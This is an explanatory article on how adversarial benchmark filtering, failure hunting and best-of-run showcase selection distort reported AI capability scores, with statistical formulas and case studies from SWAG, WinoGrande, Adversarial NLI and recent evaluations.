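# Failure hunting, adversarial filtering and showcase selection in reports of AI capabilities

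## Selected evidence about what AI can and cannot do

Reports of AI capabilities describe which tasks an artificial intelligence system can do and how well it does them. They include research papers, company announcements, test results, news stories and social media posts. Hardly any of them cover the whole range of what a system does. Someone chooses the tasks, and often which results to report, and these choices can make the system look stronger or weaker than it is.

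Much of what the public hears about AI capabilities has been selected in one of three ways. In adversarial filtering, test makers remove the questions that chosen AI models answer correctly. In failure hunting, researchers and ordinary users look for tasks that a system fails and report those. In showcase selection, developers choose the results, settings or recordings that present their systems best.

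### Benchmarks, scores and jaggedness

Most of the numbers in these reports come from benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Each task or question is called an item, and accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. When the survey came out in February 2026, leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

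A score like that is an average over items that somebody wrote, so it hides where the errors are. AI performance is called jagged because a system does very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, traced the expression to a 2023 paper that described a "jagged technological frontier" and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" a year later. The 2023 paper studied highly skilled workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved their performance by as much as 40% on work within its abilities and lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on work beyond them. These figures don't measure how much ordinary work is within AI's abilities.

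People's abilities are uneven too. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) therefore call a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human pattern, and they propose an index to measure the difference. By their definition, a model that fell short of people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged at all.

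*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same unevenness as "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and adds that a small change in phrasing or formatting can flip a result. Because ability is uneven, people can find either triumphs or blunders in the same system, depending on which they want. If ability were even, any handful of tasks would give roughly the same picture of the system.

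### How the selection happens

Adversarial filtering happens while a test is being developed. Suppose a team drafts 1,000 questions and a frontier model answers 700 correctly. The team deletes those 700 and publishes the other 300 as a hard new benchmark. The model used to filter the questions is called the adversary model. If it gave the same answers again, it would score zero on the published test, despite having answered 70% of the draft questions correctly. The filtering is reasonable, because a test on which every model scores 95% is of little use for comparing models. But readers are mistaken if they take the low score as a measure of how much of the subject the model has mastered.

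In failure hunting, someone picks an AI system and tries task after task until it fails. Professionals do this as red-teaming, an organised search for a system's vulnerabilities and limitations, while amateurs do it for fun and post a screenshot. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) shows how unrepresentative a screenshot can be. The experiment put the same family of prompts to AI models in blocks of ten sessions. Most of the replies were similar and moderately detailed, but one or two runs per type of model were far more elaborate, with exact equations, pseudocode and computing budgets. Such replies are the easiest to screenshot, quote and pass around. In the paper's words, "Frequency and persuasive force are different quantities." The same applies to screenshots of failures, although these replies stood out for being impressive.

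OpenAI was unusually open about showcase selection when it announced, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), a broad range of new results from a model it had not yet released. The 722 papers reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) fell into 372 groups of results. Every paper reports some progress, because a problem on which the model made no progress does not become a paper.

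The mathematician Terence Tao told Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, that a big crowd of people "really, really want AI success stories" and that an equally big crowd wants to dismiss all progress.

### Claims about whether, how often and which is better

Whether selection does any harm depends on the claim that someone rests on the selected case.

An existence claim is a claim that a system can succeed, or can fail, at least once on some task, so one genuine case is enough to support it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers that limits an "existence proof" to one model that behaved in a specific way at one specific time. Under this checklist, any broader claim is a general claim, including a claim that the model has a capacity or a trait. People routinely write "The model cannot count", which is a general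 claim, when their evidence only supports an existence claim such as "The model miscounted the chairs in this picture".

A single success is evidence of a capability only if it is what it seems. A correct answer could have come from the training data or from a hint in the prompt. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares recent claims that AI systems scheme against their users with the old attempts to show that apes can learn language, and recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes and use proper control conditions. With controls in place, a success still counts however many failures there are elsewhere. For example, a single computer-checked proof from the October release establishes that an AI model can prove a previously open theorem.

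A claim about how often a system succeeds or fails needs a denominator, the number of tasks or attempts from which the reported cases come. OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also reported. The 372 reported problems are therefore about 9% of those the model tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000, which is a very high rate for open research problems but one that readers could not infer from the figure "722 papers".

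Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The two figures could both be correct, because a success rate depends on the problems as well as the model, and easier problems give a higher rate. For the same reason, a firm whose work differs from a benchmark's mix of tasks cannot infer its own success rate from the overall score. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, therefore wants AI providers to report performance by task category.

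Most reports don't give a denominator, the number of problems on which the AI was tried. In a January 2026 post, Tao (2026) explained that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and make no headway have little incentive to say so, and that their posts are unlikely to go viral if they do. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven log both failures and successes on the Erdős problems, a collection of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, more than 600 of which were then open. The true success rate at the time was one or two percent. Models have since far exceeded that rate, but the bias Tao described comes from the people who report results, so it would distort the record of any model. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* also reports his caution that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude".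 Even with a denominator, a plain count gives a neglected exercise the same weight as a famous conjecture.

Some researchers correctly state what their evidence shows. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of AI agents that defend general claims contradicted by their own data, ran each prompt five times and states that five runs support claims that a behaviour exists but do not test how common it is. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks authors to report the base rate of rare misbehaviour explicitly, so that readers can see the few positive cases among the many negatives.

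Comparison claims rank one system above another, or above people. They need the same tasks, the same conditions and a selection that favours neither side. A change in conditions alone can reverse the ranking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. With two hours for each task, the top AI agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans outscored the AI two to one. A report that quotes only one of those time limits can therefore make either side look better. Conditions also affect comparisons between models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) notes that scores at a fixed computing budget "can understate or reorder systems". A filtered test is also biased against the adversary model, the one used to filter it, if that model is in the ranking, because the filter removed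 every question it got right but only some of those its rivals got right.

### When a search for failures is the right method

Suppose a company wants to know, before release, whether its model will ever explain how to make a certain poison, and tests it on a sample of ordinary requests. If the fault shows up in a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests and a test of 520, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful prompts, that chance is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. A tester who focuses on the kinds of request likely to cause trouble may find the fault in an afternoon, and one reproduced case answers the company's question. Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when an output is rare, a reproduced example is strong evidence that the model can produce it, but a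 test that finds no examples is almost no evidence that it cannot.

Finding a fault in an afternoon of testing does not show how often users will encounter it. Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on the model, but also on how testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. A success rate of nine in ten reflects both the model's weakness and the tester's skill. If the same tricks work that often on safe and unsafe models alike, the result does not help distinguish them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates can count as measurements of safety, and quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describing red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests.

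A calculation from Kaur shows how a failure can prove that a model is able to fail and still be evidence for a lower failure rate. Suppose a model is tested on 520 independent prompts, and its failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The expected number of failures is about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. If the test finds exactly one failure, the lower rate becomes about seven times as likely, relative to the higher one, as it was before the test, because one failure is fewer than expected at either rate. A reader who sees the failure without the other 519 prompts will probably conclude that the higher rate has become more likely.

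Claims about frequency therefore require tasks that resemble real use, chosen without regard to how the model does on them. The required sample is often manageable. If a model failed on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent requests would be just under 5%. For much rarer faults, the required sample becomes impractically large, and a directed search is again the better way to find them, though not to measure how often they occur.

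All of this applies to successes too. When a developer runs a system many times and publishes the best run, that run is good evidence that the system can do the task but poor evidence that it usually will.

### Arguments about general intelligence

Much of the debate over whether AI systems are generally intelligent starts from a list of tasks at which AI beats nearly everybody and a list of tasks at which it fails and people do not. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reported that many researchers conclude AI is completely different from human intelligence, far better at some tasks and far worse at others. That may well be true, but two lists of extremes would look dramatic for any system with a few areas of exceptional ability and a few gaps, and they contain no information about the tasks in between.

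*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* is a careful argument of this type. Its list of human advantages includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which frontier systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025. Essentially every puzzle was solved by at least some of the people tested, but it would be unfair to compare that collective result with one model's average. The paper also gives the more comparable figure, which is that 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded. The gap in 2025 was real, but smaller than the collective result would suggest.

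Lists of AI's strengths and weaknesses also go out of date. Morris and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the older ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%. The human average is 64.2%, so puzzles of this kind went from a weakness to a strength in one model generation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed maths and science problems that require novel insight among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. OpenAI published its model's solutions to open problems in October.

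Searching for failures is still a legitimate way to test claims about generality. Morris and colleagues treat generality as a floor, the level below which a system's abilities do not drop, so testing it means looking for the system's weakest abilities. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system can do everything people can, and a deliberate search is the quickest way to find one. But the counterexample has to be an ability the system lacks, and failure on a single test item rarely establishes that. The claim that AI is *more* uneven than people requires further evidence because it is a comparison, and a fair comparison would search equally hard for human failures. People would look very uneven if their attempts to multiply seven-digit numbers in their heads were compared with their skill at crossing a busy street.

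To judge any such report, favorable or unfavorable, a reader needs to know which tasks could have been reported, who chose among them, and by what rule. OpenAI's mathematics release provides this information better than most. The developer chose from about 4,000 problems and included those on which there was progress to report. The reader would next need to know who compiled the list of 4,000, and how. The makers of a filtered benchmark can usually provide the same information if they counted the questions they discarded. For a single screenshot of a chatbot's mistake, there is often nobody to ask, and the screenshot then supports only the claim that the chatbot made the mistake once.

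## Calculating how selection changes a score

A model that failed every question in a filtered test would usually get some of them right on a second try, because language models do not always give the same answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable.

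Each item has a probability p that the model answers it correctly on one attempt. Let E[...] be the average over all items in the draft test. The model's expected score before any filtering is then E[p].

### What a filter leaves behind

An item stays in the test if the model gets it wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. Out of N draft items, about N × E[1 − p] survive. The number that the model first fails and then answers correctly on a rerun is about N × E[p(1 − p)]. Dividing the second number by the first gives the score to expect on the filtered test:

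expected score on items failed once = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

This assumes that the model and the testing conditions stay the same and that the model remembers nothing of its first attempt. A stricter team might keep only the items that the model failed k times in a row. An item survives that filter with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the formula becomes:

expected score on items failed k times = E[p(1 − p)ᵏ] / E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

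Consider three imaginary models, each of which scores 60% on the same 1,000 draft items.

Model (a) has p = 0.6 on every item. It fails about 400 of them, but those 400 are no harder than the rest, so it scores 60% on the rerun.

Model (b) has p = 0.9 on half the items and p = 0.3 on the other half. It fails about 50 of the easier 500 and 350 of the harder 500. On a rerun of those 400 items, it answers about 45 of the 50 and 105 of the 350 correctly, for a total of 150, or 37.5%.

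Model (c) always answers the same 600 items correctly and always fails the other 400, so it scores 0% on every rerun of those 400.

| Model | Items left after one failure | Rerun score | Items left after two failures | Rerun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) p = 0.6 throughout | 400 | 60% | 160 | 60% |
| (b) p = 0.9 or 0.3 | 400 | 37.5% | 250 | 31.2% |
| (c) p = 1 or 0 | 400 | 0% | 400 | 0% |

After one round of filtering, the three models look identical because each has 400 items left and scores zero on them. Rerunning the models on those items can tell them apart, but the unfiltered score cannot be calculated from the rerun score alone. A model with p = 0.3 on all 1,000 items scores 30% before filtering and 30% when rerun on the remaining items. A model that always gets 900 items right and has p = 0.3 on the other 100 also scores 30% on the rerun, although its unfiltered score is 93%.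 These two models can be told apart by how many items the team discarded, about 300 for the first and 930 for the second.

The one-failure formula is equivalent to E[p] − Var(p) / (1 − E[p]), where Var(p) is the variance of p across items. The filter therefore lowers the rerun score to the extent that some items are harder for the model than others. The variance is 0 for model (a), 0.09 for (b) and 0.24 for (c), the largest possible for a model that averages 60%.

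Real models fall somewhere between (a) and (c). In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that success rates on individual questions fit a U-shaped curve well, with many questions near 0, many near 1 and fewer in the middle. The curve is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the model's average score and one minus that score. For this curve, the formula reduces to the average score divided by 1 + k. A model that averages 60% would score 30% on items it had failed once and 20% on items it had failed twice. This is only a rule of thumb, since Wang fitted the curve to groups of models with similar accuracy. Stronger models tended to have even more of their questions at the two extremes, which would make their rerun scores lower still.

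Repeatedly filtering such a test removes the remaining solvable items slowly. According to a formula in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the model would fail about 112 of the 1,000 items ten times in a row, and would still get between 5% and 6% of those right on the eleventh attempt.

The agent runs on SWE-bench Verified show a similar mixture. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average first attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So its results varied between attempts on more than a third of the tasks. Of all the tasks it failed on the first attempt, it would solve about 28% at least once in four more attempts.

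### Regression toward the mean

A model may fail an item because the item is hard for it or because it was unlucky on that attempt. A filter that keeps the failures collects both kinds. On a rerun, the hard items are just as hard, but the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat, so the score rises from zero even though the model hasn't improved. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. It also lowers the score on items selected because the model got them right. Model (b) would score only 75% on a rerun of the 600 items it had answered correctly. Its score across both groups would still be 60%.

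A new model of equal skill can gain even more. Suppose the new model, like model (c), gets exactly 600 of the draft items right every time, but which items it gets right is unrelated to which ones (c) does. It will get about 60% of the items that (c) failed right, so it scores about 60% on the filtered test while (c) scores zero. Rerunning (c) would not close the gap, because (c) fails the same items every time. Only unfiltered questions would show that the two are equally good. Real models differ less than this. Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy also tend to do similarly on individual questions, which makes the new model's advantage smaller.

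An experiment in *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily regression to the mean can pass for learning. The model Qwen3-8B tried 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, 128 times each, and failed 25 of them every time. When the same model repeated the procedure, unchanged, it solved 7 of those 25 at least once. Some researchers count a problem as newly within a model's reach if the model never solved it before training and solves it at least once afterwards. By that standard, this model would count as having learned 28% of its unsolved problems without any training. The average over 110 such comparisons was 17.6%. Even after 128 failures in a row, the chance of success on each attempt, p, could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

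Regression to the mean doesn't explain every change between versions of a model. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared older and newer versions item by item and found that accuracy mostly rose on items where it had been low and fell on items where it had been high, as expected from regression. But Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the opposite. Regression alone doesn't explain why two model families would differ by subject, so some of the change was probably real.

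### Keeping the best of several runs

Upward selection starts from the same random variation. Let k now be the number of runs from which a developer picks the highest score. If all the runs are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then:

expected best score = true score + cₖ × s

Here s is the standard error, the typical distance between one run's score and the true score. The constant cₖ is the average highest value among k draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two runs, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten runs and a standard error of 2 points, the gain is 1.54 × 2, or about 3 points, so a model whose true score is 60% will be reported at about 63%. Another 90 runs would add only about 2 points.

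A common shortcut replaces cₖ with √(2 ln k), but Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it holds only for large k. For ten runs with the same standard error, the shortcut would give 4.3 points.

The formula predicts the results of real runs reasonably well. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 22.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts a best run 2.8 points above the average, and the actual best was 25.2%, or 2.9 points above. Another agent's best run was only 1.0 point above its average, against a prediction of 1.5. The formula gives an expected value, so the best of any particular ten runs can be higher or lower. The effect of making more tries is also about the predicted size. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the best result inflated a system's score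 by 1.5 points with 3 tries and by 4.0 points with 50.

Picking the best whole run raises a score much less than picking the best attempt at each item. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, the best of five complete runs would score about 36% on average, compared with 34.4% for a single run. Counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded gives the 52.9% mentioned above. The 52.9% figure is a good measure of what the agent can do with five tries, as long as it is reported as a five-attempt score.

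### Correlated runs and real differences

Correlation between runs makes the gain smaller. If a test contains unusually easy questions, all ten scores are too high, and that shared error adds nothing to the gain from choosing the highest. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of tools that build machine-learning models automatically, points out that the ordinary standard error is therefore too large for this calculation. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two runs, the expected gain becomes cₖ × s × √(1 − ρ). The 3-point gain falls to about 2.2 points when ρ is 0.5, and to 1.5 when it is 0.75. When ρ is 1, every run has the same error, so there is no gain.

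For repeated runs of one model on fixed questions, the run-to-run standard error is √(E[p(1 − p)] / N), where E[p(1 − p)] is also the numerator of the filtering formula. On the 1,000 draft items, selecting the best of ten runs adds about 2.4 points for model (a), 1.9 for model (b) and nothing for model (c). Best-of-ten selection therefore raises model (b)'s score from 60% to about 62%, while filtering lowers it to 37.5%, so there is no reason to expect the two kinds of selection to cancel.

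Developers often choose among versions of a model, and these versions are also correlated. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 12 families of closely related models on a public leaderboard and found a median correlation of about 0.71. At that correlation, the 3-point gain shrinks to 1.7 points. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta privately tested 27 versions before one release. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 correlated versions require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

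The calculation needs the correlation for the score that determines the ranking. In one family that Yang and Chen trained, that correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.90 when they pooled all the questions. The ranking score gave equal weight to a large benchmark and a small one, and the small one had about 9% of the questions but produced 91% of the random variation. The estimated gain is 2.3 points with the ranking score's correlation and 1.0 with the pooled one.

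The calculations so far assume that all the candidates are equally good. If they differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if four candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. The best of the four will then on average score 2.3 points above the group's mean. On a new test, regression toward the mean will on average shrink that lead to a fifth of its size, because true differences account for only a fifth of the variance in measured scores.

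Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. When versions were compared on 16 questions, the winner's lead over the other candidates on new questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the original 16. After many rounds of selection on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points when 256 questions were used. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

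A leaderboard produces the same bias even if every developer submits a single honest run, because whoever is in first place is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that this effect, known as the winner's curse, inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Longer tests reduce the bias, but it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

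## Judging a score on a benchmark filtered against models

Test makers began filtering benchmarks because models were mastering new tests almost as soon as they appeared. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench* that the makers of GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, thought it beyond the methods of the time. Within a year GLUE was saturated, meaning that models scored so high that it left little room to measure further progress. By 2021 models had also overtaken people on its successor, SuperGLUE. Test makers can respond by writing harder questions, which is slow, or by using a model to find the hard questions in a large pool of drafts.

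### From SWAG to Dynabench

Adversarial filtering first appeared in *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a described scene. The right answer was the next caption of a real video, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. The filter replaced wrong answers that a committee of other models could easily identify as machine-written, but it did not delete any questions. People scored 88% and the best models at the time scored under 60%, but BERT, a language model that Google released later that year, scored over 86%.

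Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT did so well on the earlier SWAG benchmark. BERT scored about 75% when given only the four endings and no scene, so it had largely learned to recognise machine-written text. The team built a new version with BERT as the adversary model and a better generator of wrong endings. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people 95.6%. Selection also raised the human score. On the questions drawn from video captions, it rose from 60% to 94% after workers repeatedly removed wrong endings that sounded realistic. Those endings were arguably flaws in the questions, but the 48-point gap between people and BERT still comes from a test filtered against a model and in favour of human agreement.

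Two other methods appeared in 2019. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues) introduced AFLite, a filter that needs less computation and deletes whole items. *Adversarial NLI* had people write questions to fool a live model, and Kiela and colleagues later turned that approach into a public platform, Dynabench.

### How AFLite works

Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two nouns that could fill it. Sakaguchi and colleagues had about 53,000 items that crowd workers had checked, but many contained accidental clues. In one, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds them "exciting". A model can choose "balls" by matching one positive word with another. AFLite finds such items without anyone having to name the clue:

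1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and use it to turn every other item into a list of numbers, called a representation. The team trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 items, discarded those, and computed representations for the remaining 47,000.
2. Split the items at random into a training part of 10,000 and a held-out part with the rest.
3. Train a weak classifier on the training part. It can only add up the numbers in a representation with different weights. Have it predict the answer to every held-out item.
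4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 64 random splits.
5. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
6. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, provided that each scores at least 0.75.
7. Return to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 items or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

In the first round, an item is in the held-out part in about 50 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers get it right in 40 of those, its predictability score is 0.8 and it is a candidate for deletion. The procedure deleted about three-quarters of the items and left 12,282.

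An item can be predictable because it contains a clue or because it is easy. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) planted an artificial clue in 75% of the items in some synthetic datasets, and AFLite removed a large share of those items. They also filtered SNLI, a test of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's score fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but the human score also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The team accepts that the filter may delete easy items along with flawed ones. RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to 15 points behind. Part of that reversal may correct an inflated score, and part comes from choosing items that are hard for a model rather than for people.

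### Writing questions against a live model

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new questions while the adversary model answers them. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a label such as "contradiction", and asked for a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in the next two. Other workers then checked the statements that had fooled the model, and the test sets contain only the errors they confirmed.

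AFLite filters with weak classifiers, so the full adversary model can still answer many of the remaining items. Here an item is kept only if the adversary itself gets it wrong. BERT, the adversary in the first round, scored 0.0% on that round's test but about 87% on MNLI, an ordinary inference test. For the later rounds the team trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random each time a worker submitted a statement. A statement that fooled one copy might not fool another, so these adversaries could score above zero. They scored 19.3% in the second round and 20.4% in the third, well below the 33% that random guessing would give. The copies evidently shared many mistakes, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses of that class of model rather than of a single copy.

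In the second round, the RoBERTa copies agreed with the writer's intended label on 83% of the statements, even though the writers were trying to fool them. The test score does not show this. The checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, which reduced the error rate from 16.6% of all statements to 8.1%. The others had doubtful labels and would have counted as failures without the check.

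The choice of adversary can decide which model wins. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa after identical training on ordinary inference data.

| Test | Adversary model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa copies | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa copies | 28.8% | 22.1% |

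RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on the unfiltered test, and almost 48 points higher when the test is filtered against BERT. It scores lower than BERT when the test is filtered against other versions of RoBERTa.

### What the choice of adversary does to scores and rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary in a version of AFLite that filtered only the evaluation items. They applied it to MNLI, SNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning called Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, then scored all 18 models on each filtered set. They trained the scored models on the ordinary training data, separately from the adversaries, so only the test changed.

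Before filtering, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance. In general, stronger adversaries led to lower scores, although a few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversaries improved.

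The rankings also changed with the adversary, even when Phang and colleagues left out the models related to it. With the strongest filters, all eighteen models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, so adjacent models in the ranking were on average about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 items, the standard error of a 40% score is about 1.5 points, so much of the order would be due to chance.

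Models were penalized most when they and the adversary started from the same pretrained model. Almost all of these models fell several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. In Adversarial NLI, too, RoBERTa scored well below chance in the second and third rounds when Phang and colleagues trained it afresh on ordinary data. A model can therefore be penalized even if it was not the adversary itself.

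The filters also kept a disproportionate number of items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation item, and at least three had to agree. Agreement was very high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first pass. On the items it kept, agreement fell as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of these items were ambiguous, mislabelled or truly difficult. On a filtered test made up entirely of items with a three-to-two vote, the average annotator would score only 60%.

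Keeping only the items a model fails raises the share of flawed items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong answer key, and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It fails 98 sound items, and the key marks it wrong on the 20 faulty ones even if it answers them correctly. The share of faulty items rises from 2% of the draft to 17% of the 118 items kept.

In a 2022 version of the study, Phang and colleagues added a third method, in which a program rewords existing questions until the adversary model fails them. This method also made tests harder, and the rankings were again sensitive to the choice of adversary.

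### Bowman's argument about a score of zero

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, explains why a low score on such a test is weak evidence about a model's ability. Underclaiming is his word for reports that make AI systems look less capable than they are. If a model makes any errors, someone can build a test from only the inputs it gets wrong, and the model will score 0%. The score would be the same whether the model is usually right half the time or 999 times in 1,000. Models that closely resemble the one used to select the inputs will also do badly, whatever their ability.

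A careful person can also score badly on a benchmark filtered against them. Many disagreements between annotators on language tasks are matters of judgment, so even an excellent annotator will sometimes differ from the majority. Someone who matched the human score of 88.1% on SNLI would disagree with about 1,200 labels in 10,000. A benchmark made of only those 1,200 items would look credible, but that person would score zero on it.

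Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". He found papers that cited *Adversarial NLI* without mentioning how its makers had chosen the items. One of these papers used the *Adversarial NLI* results to assert that language models do not take negation into account.

His conclusion is hard to dispute for the adversary model, except that a model whose answers vary will score above zero on a rerun, as the formula for items failed once predicts. An unrelated model's score is more informative. Filtering hardly changes it if the two models' mistakes are independent, so a sharp fall means either that the models share weaknesses or that the remaining items are flawed. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored much lower, whichever strong adversary was used for filtering. This is evidence that many models have difficulty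 with the same items, though disputed labels also contribute to the lower scores. The scores don't show what share of the task any of these models can do.

Bowman treats comparisons between models as a separate question. He also notes that AFLite avoids the most direct form of the problem because it filters with weak models, though it can still distort absolute scores by any amount.

The argument shows that a zero-score test can exist, but not that the errors needed to build one are easy to find. In *Adversarial NLI*, workers made an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second, and the average time per confirmed error rose from 199 to 355 seconds. Nie and colleagues treat a falling error rate as a sign of a better model if the writers are equally good and the passages equally hard. Under those conditions, the number of attempts is better evidence about the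 adversary than its test score.

### What filtered tests are good for

Filtering gives scores room to rise, and it can widen the gaps between models that score nearly the same on an easy test. Le Bras and colleagues compared three models that scored 88.7%, 91.3% and 92.6% on the original SNLI. On the filtered version they scored 51.9%, 57.0% and 62.6%, so the gap between first and last grew from about 4 points to about 11. RoBERTa, the adversary, still came first. With a random training subset of the same size, the three models were only 2.3 points apart, so the smaller training set does not explain the wider gap.

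BERT likewise came first on HellaSwag, even though the dataset was filtered against it. It led an older system by about 28 points on SWAG and 14 on HellaSwag, so the filtering may have put it at some disadvantage. But leads also tend to shrink on any test where the weaker models score close to chance.

These results can be reconciled with those of Phang and colleagues, because the three models on SNLI differed considerably in strength, whereas many of the 18 were similar in strength. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where the unfiltered scores varied widely, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. A filtered test can therefore detect a large difference in ability even when it cannot rank similar models correctly.

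There is also evidence that filters remove real flaws from datasets. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on filtered and on unfiltered SNLI data and tested it on sentences designed to expose models that rely on overlapping words. On one type, the model trained on filtered data scored 46% and the other scored 28%. The deleted items had apparently made RoBERTa more likely to rely on overlapping words.

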